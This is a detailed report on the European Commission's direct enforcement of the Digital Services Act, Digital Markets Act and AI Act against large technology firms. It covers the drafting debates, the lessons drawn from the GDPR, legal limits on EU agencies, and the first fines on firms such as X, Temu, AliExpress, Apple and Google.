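# The European Commission as direct enforcer over the largest technology firms: the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act

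## Why lawmakers chose the Commission over national regulators or a new agency

Authorities in the 27 member states do most of the enforcement of European Union law. Under three recent laws, however, the European Commission itself investigates the largest technology firms, decides their cases and fines them, an arrangement known as direct enforcement that is rare in EU law. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets out what online services owe their users and society, for instance in handling illegal content, and the Commission enforces it against services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also of 2022, sets conduct rules for "gatekeepers", firms that control a core service, such as an app store or a search engine, on which other businesses depend. The Commission enforces the DMA against all gatekeepers. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems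 and models, and the Commission enforces it against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products.

The Commission is an unusual body to hold such powers. National governments nominate the 27 commissioners who lead it. It proposes EU legislation, negotiates trade agreements, and polices private firms in a few fields. The oldest is competition law, where its role dates from the 1957 Treaty of Rome. As Suzanne Vergnolle pointed out in *A New European Enforcer?* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), most of its departments write rules and have little experience applying them to companies.

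### The normal arrangement

By default, the EU adopts the rules and national authorities apply them, which lawyers call "indirect administration". *An Institutional Roadmap to Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws* (de Streel, 2021) compares the two versions of this system. Under the country-of-origin version, the authority of the state where a firm is based supervises it for the whole Union. Under the country-of-destination version, used in consumer protection and telecoms, each state where the firm sells its services has a role in supervising it.

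National authorities enforce most EU law, but the Commission reviews large cross-border mergers and the European Central Bank supervises more than 100 significant banks. In both cases, numerical thresholds identify the firms whose conduct matters to the whole EU market. The DSA and DMA adopted the same method.

### What the data protection law taught

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in May 2018, follows the country-of-origin model. Under its "one-stop shop", a firm active across the EU deals with one lead regulator, that of the country where it has its main establishment. The lead regulator must consult its counterparts before it decides, and if they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, can settle the dispute. Google, Facebook, Apple and Twitter had all chosen Ireland, Newman reported for the news service MLex in *Digital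 Services Act debate risks flashpoint over EU 'power grab'* (2021). The Irish Data Protection Commission therefore became lead regulator for much of Silicon Valley.

One GDPR complaint against Facebook took more than four and a half years to reach a final decision. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed it with Austria's regulator on behalf of a Facebook user on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. Facebook had written personalised advertising into its terms of service and treated it as part of a contract, so that it would not need the user's separate consent. The case went to the Irish regulator because Facebook's European headquarters are in Dublin. A draft Irish decision, which became public in October 2021, accepted the contract argument and proposed a fairly small fine for poor transparency. Other national regulators objected. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board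 rejected Ireland's position on the contract argument, and the Irish regulator then fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €210 million.

Vergnolle drew a different lesson from that dispute, arguing that data protection specialists were poorly placed to interpret a contract and that ordinary courts would have handled the question more smoothly. If she is right, the problem came partly from giving the question to a specialised authority, and transferring that authority's powers from Dublin to Brussels would not fix that part of the problem.

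The harshest figures on the Irish regulator come from noyb, which files complaints with it and is not a neutral source. Its founder, Max Schrems, says that the regulator dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) repeats both claims in arguing for an independent EU enforcement body. The regulator has answered that it resolves many complaints amicably, as Irish law allows. Complaints that end this way leave no formal decision to count. The regulator can also point to large fines, above all the €1.2 billion it imposed on Meta in May 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. But that fine is weaker evidence in its defence than the amount suggests, because the Irish draft decision contained no fine and the European Data Protection Board instructed the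 regulator to add one.

Much of this record dates from after lawmakers made the choice it is now used to justify. When the Commission published its proposals in December 2020, the GDPR had applied for two and a half years and the Facebook case was still open. The evidence available to lawmakers was a backlog in Dublin, open complaints from German regulators and, from March 2021, a European Parliament resolution critical of enforcement. In *The DSA Draft*, a paper for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now interface), Jaursch (2021) judged that three years of the GDPR had not changed platforms' data practices very much. That was a reasonable reading of thin evidence, and nearly everyone in the debate shared it.

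### The choice in the drafting, 2020 to 2022

The Commission had sought an enforcement role before. According to Jaursch, its 2012 draft of the GDPR would have let it coordinate some of the enforcement, but the final law did not include that role. In December 2020 the Commission sought a larger role in its proposals for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, though its request differed between the two.

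The Commission proposed to enforce the DMA almost entirely by itself. It would designate the gatekeepers, specify their obligations, monitor them and fine them, while a committee of member-state representatives gave non-binding advice. It modelled this arrangement on antitrust, where it had decades of practice.

The DSA proposal gave the Commission a less direct role, perhaps because that law also covers thousands of small services. Each member state would name an independent national authority as its Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in a firm's home country would supervise even the very large platforms. The Commission, or a new advisory board of coordinators, could ask that coordinator to investigate a suspected breach. If the breach persisted, the Commission could take over the case. One German commentator whom Jaursch quotes called this "leading from behind" by the Commission.

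Others thought the proposals already gave the Commission too much power. In Newman's January 2021 report, Aurelien Portuese of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, called the two proposals a "power grab" that would shrink the role of national courts. Ben Wagner of Delft University of Technology objected more narrowly that powers over illegal content and free expression should belong to an independent regulator, which the Commission is not. Irene Roche Laguna, a Commission official, replied that national solutions might be insufficient and that member states would clash over how to proceed.

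Member states soon clashed over the DSA itself. France, backed by other large states, wanted authorities in the country of destination to have their own powers, so that French regulators could act against a platform based in Dublin. Ten countries led by Ireland defended the country-of-origin principle. Around October 2021, a French-led group took up another idea, giving the Commission exclusive powers over the very large platforms (Buri and van Hoboken 2021, *The General Approach of the Council on the Digital Services Act*).

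The Council, where the national governments sit, adopted that idea on 25 November 2021. In its text, a new Article 44a gave the Commission sole charge of the duties that apply only to the largest services: assessing and reducing systemic risks, special transparency, and access to data. For the duties that bind all platforms, such as handling notices of illegal content, the home state could act as long as the Commission had not opened proceedings on the same matter. Smaller services stayed with their home regulator. This compromise could hold because France got the biggest platforms out of Dublin's sole control, while the Irish-led group kept the country-of-origin principle for all other services without having to share enforcement with 26 other national authorities.

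National statements in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) show varying support for the Commission's role. Germany welcomed a stronger role as a way to ensure effective enforcement but wanted member states to keep their own competences. Luxembourg welcomed the Commission's exclusive powers and noted that they matched the DMA. Poland and Hungary backed the compromise or its general aims but wanted destination countries to be more involved, since their regulators know the local law and context. None of the governments that filed statements asked for a new agency.

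The DMA was less contentious on this point. The Council agreed its position unanimously on the same day, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry), 25 November 2021* (2021). In June 2021, the heads of the national competition authorities had argued for a right to enforce the DMA alongside the Commission, as they do with EU competition law. Under the DMA as adopted, national authorities may help with investigations, but only the Commission can impose fines and remedies.

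Parliament was the institution most open to an agency. It passed a resolution asking the Commission to assess whether an existing or new EU body could handle enforcement, and members tabled amendments on the subject during the DSA negotiations. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) notes that the final DSA did not adopt the idea. Parliament's lead committee on the DMA also wanted a high-level group of digital regulators, and the final DMA includes one that coordinates but cannot decide cases. Both laws passed in 2022 with the Commission as enforcer over the largest firms, and the DSA kept the substance of the Council's division of labour.

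### Three models and the best case for each

National enforcement had more advantages than the Irish experience suggests. De Streel, in a study financed by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, explains them using the economics of federalism. Local authorities know more about local conditions, different countries can try different remedies and learn from one another, and a single central policy cannot reflect preferences that differ between countries. Small businesses also find it easier to complain to a nearby authority. This argument is strong in a case about whether a post in Hungarian breaks Hungarian law.

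The case for national regulators is weaker for the design of a recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees. Platforms run broadly the same systems in every member state, so separate remedies demanded by several authorities would mostly conflict. The analysis is also expensive, so it makes little sense to repeat it 27 times. And a home regulator has no particular reason to consider how its leniency harms users in other member states. These points persuaded de Streel that enforcement against the largest firms belonged at EU level, and Jaursch thought the same of the duties concerning platform design.

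A new EU agency could also have centralised enforcement, but the best case for choosing the Commission was speed. The Commission already existed, had investigated Google and Microsoft under competition law, and could combine what it learned under several laws, provided that the law allowed it to share the information. De Streel accepted the choice on these grounds as an interim solution, but doubted the Commission's capacity. It planned to have 80 full-time staff working on the DMA by 2025. De Streel quotes a rough calculation by the regulatory economist Richard Feasey that 14 likely gatekeeper services with 18 obligations would create up to 252 separate points of compliance to monitor.

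Jaursch was less persuaded that using an existing body would save time, because building expertise there also takes years. For example, Germany's Federal Office of Justice received its first tasks under a national platform law in 2017, but its responsible department gained oversight powers only in mid-2021. He proposed a European Digital Services Coordinator solely for social media and search engines. It would enforce the rules on audits, risk assessments and recommender systems, and leave the removal of illegal content to national authorities and courts. He mainly argued that the supervisor has to be free of both industry and government because citizens form their political opinions on these services and people in power promote themselves there.

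De Streel wanted a broader European Platform Agency in the medium to long term, covering the DMA, related consumer law, and possibly the DSA, data protection and competition law. His central argument, which is hard to answer, is that EU law holds national regulators to strict independence requirements that the Commission itself would probably fail, since it also proposes legislation and has geopolitical ambitions. In 2021 this was a worry about institutional design, as politics had not yet visibly influenced a DSA or DMA decision.

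Those who favoured EU-level enforcement mainly disagreed about timing and about whether an interim solution would ever end. Jaursch had already warned that regulators and governments cling to powers they hold.

### The Meroni limit, and what ESMA and AMLA may do

An agency also faced a legal objection. The Court of Justice has limited how far the Commission and other EU institutions can delegate the powers that the treaties give them to outside bodies. The leading case is *Meroni* (1958), which concerned the European Coal and Steel Community. The Community's executive, the High Authority, had delegated the running of a ferrous scrap supply scheme to separate bodies. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, because a court can review their use strictly against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy.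 Delegating such discretion would replace the choices of the institution that the treaty made responsible with those of the delegate. The scrap bodies had too much discretion, so the delegation was not allowed.

For decades many lawyers read this as a bar to strong EU regulators. The Court loosened it in 2014, in a case the United Kingdom brought over the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). An EU regulation on short selling (betting on a fall in prices by selling borrowed securities) let ESMA issue binding measures when there was a threat to financial stability or the orderly functioning of financial markets. Deciding whether such a threat exists takes judgment, but the Court upheld the power because the legislation set conditions for its use, ESMA had to consult before acting, and courts could review the measures.

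Analysts disagree about how much room this leaves for a digital agency. De Streel concluded that lawmakers could create one without changing the treaties if they defined its powers narrowly enough. Zenner and Koomen accept that the 2014 judgment softened the rule but still call fully independent authorities "constitutionally fragile" without treaty change. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, considers each power separately, which seems more useful. Requesting information, inspecting premises and identifying a breach are fairly technical tasks. Deciding which firms fall under the law and judging whether a platform has done enough about a loosely defined risk, such as the spread of harmful content, involve more discretion. Fines could count as technical if the law set clear criteria for them. *Meroni* therefore restricts an agency's powers more than it prevents lawmakers from creating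 one, although any firm the agency fined could use the ruling as an obvious first ground of appeal.

The powers of two financial agencies show what lawmakers now consider permissible. ESMA directly supervises credit rating agencies and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades. It can investigate and fine them without going through national regulators. Its chair serves a five-year term, renewable once, and can be removed only for serious misconduct or incapacity. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), established in June 2024, will directly supervise 40 complex cross-border financial groups. A chair and five independent full-time members will decide on breaches and penalties. Both agencies charge fees to the firms they oversee, which partly protects them from political pressure through the budget. The Court of Justice can annul their decisions or change their fines.

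AMLA also illustrates the delay that worried supporters of the Commission. Bruegel expects it to become fully operational about four years after its founding, with slightly more than 400 staff. The first DMA rules applied in May 2023, less than two and a half years after the Commission proposed them. An agency on AMLA's timetable would not have been fully operational by then, even if work on it had begun on the day of the proposal.

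## The Digital Services Act: supervising the largest platforms

On 25 April 2023 the Commission picked the first 19 services it would supervise under the DSA, 17 platforms and two search engines. It fined none of them until December 2025. In *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment*, Jóźwiak (2025) counted more than 70 requests for information and 14 formal proceedings by November 2025, but only two closing decisions. In both, the Commission accepted promises from the firm.

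### How a case proceeds

The Commission begins supervising a service when it formally designates it as having passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users, about 10% of the EU population. It added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of designated services in August 2026. The stricter duties apply from four months after designation. The main duty is to assess each year the "systemic risks" that the service creates, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and damage to elections, public health or the wellbeing of minors. The provider must then take reasonable measures against those risks. It must also pay for an independent audit, publish an archive of the advertisements it carries and give researchers access to data.

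Only the Commission enforces these extra duties, but it shares enforcement of the general ones with the national Digital Services Coordinators. The coordinators also pass complaints to the Commission and sit on the European Board for Digital Services, whose opinions the Commission must consider but need not follow.

The case against Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, went through nearly every stage of the enforcement process. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials sent the company formal requests for information in June and October 2024 and opened proceedings on 31 October. Opening proceedings does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. An independent testing organisation then bought products on Temu for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests.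 Some of the baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities supplied further data. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2025. A firm that receives such findings may read the investigation file and reply in writing.

A case can then end in two ways. The firm can offer commitments, which the Commission makes binding instead of imposing a fine. Otherwise the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision and fine the firm up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Temu received such a decision on 28 May 2026. Its 2024 risk assessment breached the Act because it relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about Temu's own service, and did not properly examine how Temu's recommender system and influencer promotions could spread illegal products.

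Temu then had three months to submit an action plan, the Board had one month to comment on it, and the Commission had another month to decide. The Commission backed the plan on 26 October, as Euronews reported in *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

A firm that still does not comply faces periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. A firm with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year would risk at most €5 million a day. Summaries often misstate this ceiling. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), for instance, puts it at 5% of worldwide annual turnover per day, which would equal a firm's entire yearly revenue after 20 days. The confusion probably comes from the clumsy wording of Article 76, which refers to "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". Article 52, which governs the equivalent national penalties,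 makes it clearer that the base is one day's turnover.

The supervised firms pay for this work through an annual fee. The DSA caps it at 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income in the previous year, so a provider that makes no profit pays nothing.

### The first three fines

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the decision concerned three transparency duties. X sold its "blue checkmark", once a sign that the company had verified an account, to anyone who paid, which exposed users to impersonation scams. Its advertising archive was unreliable and incomplete. X also obstructed researchers who were entitled to public data, for example by banning them from collecting it themselves under its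 terms of service. The decision did not resolve the more difficult part of the investigation, on illegal content and the manipulation of information.

The follow-up was less straightforward than in Temu's case. X submitted an action plan on advertising and data access, but on 15 June 2026 the Board judged it insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission still accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X had to take into account. It gave X six months to carry out the changes and then have them audited (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

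The Board had reason to worry about the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, note that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of DSA audits. During the American election of 2024 and the German election of 2025, they also used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users, then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower threshold alone excluded 49% of the posts. X could approve every researcher who applies and still supply data with similar gaps, since its plan promises only "appropriate volumes" without defining them. An auditor who checks only that X has an application procedure would miss these gaps.

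The Commission imposed the largest of the three fines, €550 million, on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress on 20 July 2026. It found that AliExpress had failed both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal goods. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company judged its moderation by a single flattering metric, while its own tests found counterfeit clothing and unsafe toys that stayed online for weeks after being flagged. AliExpress did not enforce its penalties against rogue sellers, and its recommender system promoted illegal products before moderators removed them. The Commission reduced the fine somewhat because the DSA was still new, according to Retail Insight Network's *EU fines AliExpress €550m*. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it planned to appeal.

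| Firm and outcome | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Months from opening to decision | Of these, months after preliminary findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, €120 million fine | 18 December 2023 | July 2024 | 5 December 2025 | 24 | 17 |
| AliExpress, €550 million fine | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026 | 28 | 13 |
| Temu, €200 million fine | 31 October 2024 | July 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 19 | 10 |
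| Meta, binding commitments | April 2024 | October 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 31 | 13 |

### Commitments and open cases

Meta's commitments cover the tools that Facebook and Instagram users have for reporting illegal content and contesting the removal of their own posts. The Commission had criticised both tools in October 2025. Meta now has four months to make them easier to find and use, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Commitments suit this problem because the remedy is a visible change to an interface. They also spare the Commission a lawsuit over a fine, although users waited 31 months for Meta to make them.

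Three days later, on 3 December 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements with billions of views in the EU, many of them using AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. Coordinators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria had forwarded complaints. The Commission says the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports and suggests that Meta verify its advertisers' identities. Meta can still reply, and the Commission has made no final decision.

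On 6 November 2026, the Commission sent TikTok preliminary findings about its "For You" feed. The Commission believes the algorithm can draw children and vulnerable users into a "rabbit hole" of harmful content, a concern it had already raised when it opened proceedings in February 2024. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). This case will probably be harder to prove than those against the marketplaces. A laboratory test can show that a charger is unsafe, but to show that a feed harms its viewers and that TikTok's countermeasures were unreasonable, the Commission needs contested evidence about psychology and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

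### Why the first fine took so long

The Commission had to build its enforcement staff almost from scratch, and it expected X to challenge any decision. Two years is quick by the standard of competition law, which Jóźwiak uses for comparison. The Commission took nearly seven years to decide its competition case over Google's shopping service.

These reasons do not fully explain the X case. Its three issues were fairly simple, and the Commission had set out its objections by July 2024. It then took another 17 months to reach a decision. During that time, Donald Trump returned to the White House with the support of X's owner, Elon Musk, and the EU negotiated a trade deal with Washington. In April 2025 anonymous sources suggested that a fine would come that summer, but none came. According to press reports, officials were weighing the risk of antagonising Trump. The Commission repeatedly denied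 that the DSA was a bargaining chip in the trade talks.

The timing alone does not show whether politics affected the X decision. The Commission took four months longer over its case against AliExpress, a Chinese company, but that decision covered a much harder subject and would be expected to take longer. At most, the dates suggest that politics may have delayed the X decision by some months. They give no sign that politics prevented it, since the Commission issued the decision while Washington was still demanding concessions on the EU's digital rules.

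The Commission has clearly produced more since then. It issued no fines in the first 31 months after designating the first services, then three in less than eight months. Between 6 November and 3 December 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings and accepted Meta's commitments. But most of this comes from cases opened in 2024 that it has now finished investigating, and there is little evidence that a typical case moves faster. The preliminary findings on scam advertisements took 31 months, longer than the whole X case. Even the 19 months for Temu slightly overstate the Commission's speed, because the fine covered only the risk assessment. The Commission issued its findings on Temu's measures to reduce those risks on 17 November 2026, and that part of the case remains open.

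Jóźwiak observed in 2025 that the Commission had started with "low-hanging regulatory fruit", and the first three fines fit that description. Two concern illegal or unsafe products, which other EU laws define in detail, and the third concerns transparency. None required the Commission to say when a platform's design endangers elections, free expression or mental health, the questions that made the systemic-risk rules controversial.

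### The Commission's record in court

Firms can challenge DSA decisions in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. Most rulings so far concern designation, and the Commission has won those.

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, argued that only shoppers who viewed goods from outside sellers should count as platform users, which would have given it about 30 million users instead of 83 million. In September 2025 the General Court held that the Commission could count everyone, because Zalando could not tell which shoppers had viewed those goods. Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that marketplaces do not create systemic risks. It lost that November because the court accepted that lawmakers could reasonably consider the large-scale sale of illegal goods a danger. The fines on Temu and AliExpress rest on the same premise. Zalando and Amazon have both appealed,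 and the Commission has filed a cross-appeal in Amazon's case, Peers notes.

Stripchat, an adult video site, continued to challenge its designation after the Commission had withdrawn it. The General Court agreed that the company still had an interest in a ruling, but upheld the original designation on 14 October 2026, as Baldari (2026) reported in *Il Tribunale UE conferma*. The grounds for the challenge included legal certainty, equal treatment and the company's right to be heard, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). Challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos were still pending that month.

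Meta and TikTok contested their supervisory fees for 2023, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission decisions that set them. The Commission had included its method for counting users, which determines each firm's share, in those decisions. The DSA required it to adopt the method in a delegated act, a more formal type of legislation that Parliament and the Council can block. The court left the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct this. The error was one of legal form, and the court did not question the principle that firms should pay for their supervision.

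These rulings are a weak guide to whether the fines will hold up in court. Counting users is a much narrower exercise than judging whether a risk assessment was diligent, and a court could most easily disagree with the Commission about diligence. X, its parent company xAI Holdings and Musk filed three separate challenges on 16 February 2026, the first against any DSA fine, as Agence Europe reported in *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*.

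### The missing independence rule

Article 50 of the DSA requires national coordinators to act with "complete independence" and to take no instructions from any other public authority or private party. The DSA contains no such rule for the Commission, which supervises the services with the most influence over public debate. Ilaria Buri pointed out this gap in *A Regulator Caught Between Conflicting Policy Objectives* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), before the Commission had taken any DSA decisions.

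Buri was concerned about the Commission's other work more than about bribery or lobbying. Under the DSA, the Commission is meant to protect users' privacy, for instance, but it also negotiates data transfers with the United States, and the Court of Justice had struck down two of its transfer arrangements for protecting Europeans too weakly. In May 2022 the Commission had also proposed a law that would require services to scan private messages for child abuse material. Buri asked whether an institution that defends such a proposal could judge neutrally if a platform's own scanning goes too far.

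In Verfassungsblog's *Independence as a Desideratum* (2025), Harfst, Mast and Schulz found signs that the Commission had shown both too much and too little zeal. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, published a letter warning Musk about "harmful content" just before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. Readers could not tell whether Breton wrote as a politician or as a regulator. The suspected delay in the X case was a sign of too little zeal. The three scholars attribute both problems to the Commission's structure, since the full College of Commissioners must approve sensitive decisions and Parliament can vote the College out of office.

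The Commission disowned Breton's letter at the time, saying he had not agreed its timing or wording with his colleagues. More generally, it says it enforces the law on the evidence, whatever the state of relations with Washington. Its defenders can cite the Treaty on European Union, which requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids commissioners to take instructions from governments. This argument is stronger than critics tend to allow, but it covers only outside pressure. Commissioners are also responsible for trade policy, and the treaty cannot stop them from weighing a fine against it.

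Others have proposed a separate agency, but a smaller change would be to protect the enforcement staff within the Commission. Harfst and colleagues cite the example of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which is part of the Commission but whose director-general may not take instructions on certain statistical tasks. They concede that commissioners would still control budgets and appointments.

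### The free-speech objection

Other critics object to the powers themselves, whoever holds them. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in a staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, that platforms tend to apply one set of content rules worldwide, so European demands end up restricting what Americans can say to each other. The report also accused the Commission of treating ordinary political opinion as unlawful. Its best-known example was an exercise at a May 2025 Commission workshop that presented the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

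The Commission rejected the charge as unfounded. It replied that the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws and does not require platforms to remove lawful posts. The law gives users a right to contest removals. The Commission presented Meta's commitments of November 2026 partly as a protection for freedom of expression.

The record so far favours the Commission, since none of the first three fines punished a platform for leaving up a lawful opinion. ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), from a campaign group that supports X in court, calls the DSA a censorship law, yet the fine it attacks concerns checkmarks, advertising records and research data. Still, the Commission's reply is incomplete, because the duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" can reach lawful material, and a platform facing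 a fine of 6% of turnover may decide it is safer to hide a post than defend it. European groups have shared some of this unease. During the 2022 negotiations, 38 digital rights organisations warned against letting the executive alone make decisions that affect expression in a crisis.

On 9 January 2026 Polish President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have applied the DSA in Poland and let officials order the blocking of certain illegal content. He compared this to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. The Commission had already taken Poland and four other states to the Court of Justice in May 2025 for failing to set up a fully empowered coordinator. The veto could not affect the Commission's own powers, which come directly from the EU regulation. Because it blocked a national regulator, it left only the Commission and the coordinators in the platforms' home countries with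 full DSA powers over the largest platforms that Poles use.

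## The Digital Markets Act: fines, trade threats and proposals for an independent agency

National authorities can find breaches and impose fines under the DSA but not under the DMA, so the DMA relies more fully on direct enforcement by the Commission than either of the other two laws. Its preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, describes the Commission as "the sole authority empowered to enforce this Regulation".

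### What the Commission alone can do

National competition authorities may investigate a suspected breach of the DMA on their own territory, but they must tell the Commission first and stop as soon as it opens proceedings. One government can ask the Commission to investigate systematic breaches, and three together can ask it to consider designating a new gatekeeper. The Commission must examine these requests within four months but can turn them down. It has no duty to follow up complaints from rivals or users. National courts can hear private claims under the DMA, though they may not contradict a Commission decision. If the Commission chooses not to act, no other regulator can enforce the DMA, although national competition law still applies.

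In a non-compliance case, the Commission sends the gatekeeper preliminary findings and tries to decide within 12 months of opening it. If it finds a breach, it can order the firm to stop and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. The ceiling rises to 20% if the firm commits a similar breach on the same service within eight years. Three non-compliance decisions in eight years, even about different services, allow the Commission to investigate systematic non-compliance. If the firm has also kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can impose structural remedies, such as the sale of part of the business, or temporarily ban related acquisitions. Google received two non-compliance decisions on one day in July 2026, one short of the three needed for such an investigation.

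The DMA allows binding commitments, like those that ended Meta's DSA case, only in investigations of systematic non-compliance. In other DMA cases, a firm that wants to avoid a fine has to change its conduct and persuade the Commission to close the case.

Specification decisions set out what a firm must do to comply, without judging whether it has broken the law, and carry no fine. The Commission must adopt them within six months of opening proceedings. It opened two proceedings for Google on 27 January 2026 and decided both on 16 July, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). One decision requires Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini, so that users can, for example, call up a rival by voice. Users should see the changes from July 2027. The other requires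 Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines and AI chatbots that offer search from January 2027.

These measures bind Google, although the press release calls them "guidance", and the Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its turnover for ignoring them. Google has challenged the data-sharing order in court, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

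### The fines on Apple, Meta and Google

The gatekeepers' duties took effect on 7 March 2024. On 25 March the Commission opened the four cases that have led to fines.

| Firm and conduct | Preliminary findings | Decision | Months from opening to decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, limits on steering in the App Store | 24 June 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 | €500 million |
| Meta, "consent or pay" advertising | 1 July 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 | €200 million |
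| Google, favouring its own services in Search | 19 March 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 28 | €460 million |
| Google, limits on steering in the Play Store | 19 March 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 28 | €430 million |

"Steering" means telling customers about offers outside an app store and sending them there to buy. Apple's original terms banned it within apps. Under its later terms, a developer could link to a single outside page, but Apple showed users a warning screen and charged the developer a commission on later sales. The breach had been going on for about 13 months when the Commission gave Apple 60 days to end it. Apple said it would appeal, according to SCL's *European Commission issues Apple with fine under Digital Markets Act*.

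Apple argued that the law was too new and unclear to justify a fine, and that the Commission should have assessed the impact of the breach. In its decision, the European Commission replied that it had discussed the rule with Apple repeatedly since October 2023 without getting substantial changes, though it did accept the law's novelty as a reason for a lower fine. It also said it had no duty to measure impact, because the DMA lists only gravity, duration and recurrence as factors in setting a fine. Lawmakers wrote the DMA largely to avoid the long arguments about effects on competition that the Commission's antitrust cases usually involve.

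Meta offered Facebook and Instagram users a choice between letting it combine their personal data for advertising and paying for an ad-free subscription. If users refuse to have their data combined, the DMA entitles them to an equivalent service that uses less of it. The European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) limits the breach to March 2024 until November 2024, when Meta introduced a free version with less personalised ads. The Commission was still assessing that version when it imposed the fine.

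Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results better positions and richer displays than its rivals' results. In the Play Store, it limited developers' ability to steer users to offers elsewhere and charged developers fees that were too high and ran for too long. Google had 60 days to treat rival services fairly in Search and to let developers promote and sell their offers elsewhere. Its rivals were preparing damages claims within a week, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026). Since national courts may not contradict the Commission's finding, the claimants would mainly have to prove their losses.

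All these fines are far below the legal maximum of 10% of annual turnover. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which has a turnover of roughly €355 billion a year, the maximum was about €35 billion. The €460 million search fine was 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, or about eleven hours' revenue. Apple's fine was 0.14% of its turnover. The digital-rights network EDRi doubted that such low fines would change the firms' conduct (*Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act*, 2025).

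The penalties for continued non-compliance are more threatening. As under the DSA, they can reach 5% of daily turnover for each day. For Alphabet, that is nearly €49 million a day, so the total could exceed the search fine within ten days.

### What changed for developers and users

Apple avoided a further fine by changing how iPhone users choose their browser and other default apps. It redesigned the browser choice screen, put the default settings in one menu and allowed users to delete Safari. The Commission closed its investigation into these choices on the day it fined Apple over steering.

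Google had begun changing its services before the European Commission fined it. It was testing new displays for shopping, hotel and flight results, which the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes as "substantial progress towards compliance". It had also introduced new steering terms. The Commission was still assessing most of these changes and discussing how the search decision should apply to Google's AI-generated answers.

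App developers are less satisfied with Apple. The Coalition for App Fairness's *DMA Health Check* (2026), published a year after the fine, accuses Apple of still taking commissions at every point of contact between developers and their users. The coalition represents firms that would pay less if its view prevailed, but if the accusation is correct, the Commission has had grounds to impose daily penalties since the summer of 2025.

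Critics of the DMA say that these changes make products worse for users. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the July decision "product degradation" pushed by self-serving complainants, according to Shopifreaks' *EU fines Google €890M for favoring its own services in search results* (2026). Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back some features in the EU, including iPhone screen mirroring on a Mac, and blamed the DMA's interoperability rules. Both companies have an interest in making the law look harmful, but people who wanted a convenient feature are still worse off without it. The Commission's decisions contain little evidence of benefits that would outweigh this, because it can establish a breach without showing that users would be better off.

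### Did tariff threats delay the decisions?

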